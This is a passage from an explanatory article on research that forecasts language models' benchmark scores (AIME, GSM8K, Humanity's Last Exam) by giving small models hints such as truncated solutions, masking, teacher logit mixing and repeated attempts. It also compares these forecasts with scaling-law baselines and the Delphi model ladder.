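The 88-point miss also came more from sampling than from the sigmoid's shape. The researchers drew ten answers per AIME problem, or 600 from each model. In a later experiment they drew 4,096 per problem, and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models scored 0.18% and 0.67%. At those rates, we would expect about one correct answer in 600 from the smaller model and four from the other. Getting none instead of one from the smaller model is enough to make the fitted slope extremely steep. A sigmoid fitted to the more precise scores predicts 22% for the 32-billion-parameter model, about 9 points too high.

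The hinted forecast used 210 answers per problem, because it combined two methods at ten hint levels with the unhinted test. With the same number of unhinted answers, the baseline's forecast would typically have been between 12% and 36%. That is still less reliable than the hinted forecast, which was off by 3 points, so hints seem to be a better use of the same number of answers, but the advantage is far smaller than 88 to 3.

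More sampling wouldn't help the baseline on Delphi. It already had about 49,000 unhinted answers for each budget below 10²³ FLOPs, so sampling noise had little effect on the scores. They stayed near the floor up to 10²² FLOPs and gave no indication of the rise that followed. This makes Delphi the best evidence for hinting, although it is only one ladder and one benchmark.

The comparison doesn't include a shared-slope law, which could take its slope from families that already score well above zero and wouldn't need hints. Since the shared-slope law has been hard to beat in other comparisons, it would have been a more demanding test than a sigmoid fitted to two or three near-zero scores.

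### Repeated attempts as a hint

Another way to raise scores is to give a model k attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The researchers treated this as a hint with H = log₂ k, so doubling the attempts raises H by 1. The joint law fitted the results well and usually gave better forecasts than the baseline, but worse ones than the average of truncation and masking. Repeated attempts require only a way to check answers, not worked solutions, but a model that solves one problem in a thousand needs hundreds of attempts before its score rises much.

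*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) also forecast success over repeated attempts. It compared laws based on compute, on model size and training tokens, and on the probability that a model gives to a reference solution. The parameters of the probability-based law were stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, whereas those of the other two stabilized only over the last 1.5 to 2.5 orders. All three laws nevertheless predicted performance about equally well.

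### The Delphi team's own forecast

The team that built Delphi had already used a two-step law to forecast its score on GSM8K without hints. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one of the ladder's models, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs. For the first step, the team used bits per byte, a form of task loss that measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of the solution.

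The second step was the difficult one because the small Delphi models scored no better than chance, so the team could not fit a sigmoid to their accuracy. They fitted it to outside models instead, including some from the Qwen3, Llama and OLMo 2 families. Like Meta's forecast for Llama 3, this assumes that models with the same task loss reach the same accuracy, whoever trained them.

The ladder is better known for its forecast of pretraining loss. Before the largest run, the team used models with at most about one three-hundredth of that run's compute to publish a prediction within 0.2% of the final loss. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes this as predicting "performance", but the figure is for loss, not benchmark scores. *Meta Models* (2026) puts the team's average error in loss over all seven large runs at 0.018 nats, compared with 0.149 for an ordinary scaling law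 based on parameters and tokens.

The Stanford researchers found GSM8K accuracy much harder to predict when they re-created the two-step forecast. When they fitted both steps to the small Delphi models alone, the law predicted a score near zero for the largest model, with errors of 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven outside models gave a good fit for the second step, but the first step then became the weak point. The 10²³-FLOP model is close to the steepest part of the sigmoid, where a small error in bits per byte causes a large error in accuracy. The forecasts were still poor when the fit included few small models.

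The researchers object that a developer training a model beyond the scale of any public one couldn't borrow stronger models in this way. That is true, but logit mixing has a similar weakness. It needs an outside teacher model that does much better on the benchmark than the models it helps, although seeing the solution makes that easier. The teacher must also divide text into the same tokens as those models. Llama 3.1 could teach the Delphi models only because they use the Llama 3 tokenizer.

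### When the teacher helps weak models more

No suitable outside teacher was readily available for the released families, so each family's second-largest model served as the teacher, with the solution in its prompt. On AIME, this worked reasonably well for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels, the opposite of what the law assumes.

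This is because the same H tends to help small models more. A small model's raw scores tend to be flatter, with less difference between its first choice and the rest, so the teacher's scores override them more easily. At H = 1, when the teacher and the model it was helping preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice ranked first 51% of the time for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

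Rescaling the teacher's scores to have the same spread as the small model's scores mostly corrected the order and lowered the forecast error for the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.4 to 4.8 points. The researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME, so a developer using logit mixing should first check that larger models score higher at every hint level.

### Ranking models that all score near zero

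Hints can also help a developer compare two small models without forecasting a larger one's score. The researchers chose seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and another seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. They established the true order with at least 1,000 unhinted answers per problem, then tried to recover that order from far fewer answers.

Ranking the models by one answer per problem, with a truncated solution given as a hint, was about as accurate as ranking them by five unhinted answers on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam. Compared with a single unhinted answer, one hinted answer put roughly 17 more of every 100 pairs of models in the right order on AIME, and about 14 more on Humanity's Last Exam. Ranking models by their loss on the worked solutions was less reliable, and on Humanity's Last Exam it did slightly worse than chance.

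The type of hint mattered here too. Masking was no better than an unhinted answer on AIME, because some families gained more from it than others, which changed their ranking. Such differences matter less within one family than between developers, but they could mislead someone comparing training recipes. A recipe that makes a model good at using hints may not make it good at solving problems alone.

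### Where the solutions come from

Every method except repeated attempts requires a correct worked solution to each problem. GSM8K includes these solutions. For AIME, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of them, with GPT-5.4 helping on a few hard problems, and GPT-5.5 wrote those for Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer, then had another model rewrite each one to stop before the final step. Four of the 600 AIME solutions and two of the 1,760 for Humanity's Last Exam still gave the answer away.

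This was possible because the models they were forecasting were much weaker than the models that wrote the solutions. A developer forecasting a new frontier model on problems that no existing model can solve would need people to write the solutions, and the researchers expect such benchmarks to become harder to build. The method is easier to apply when stronger models can already solve the test, such as when a developer is forecasting a smaller model or choosing between training recipes.
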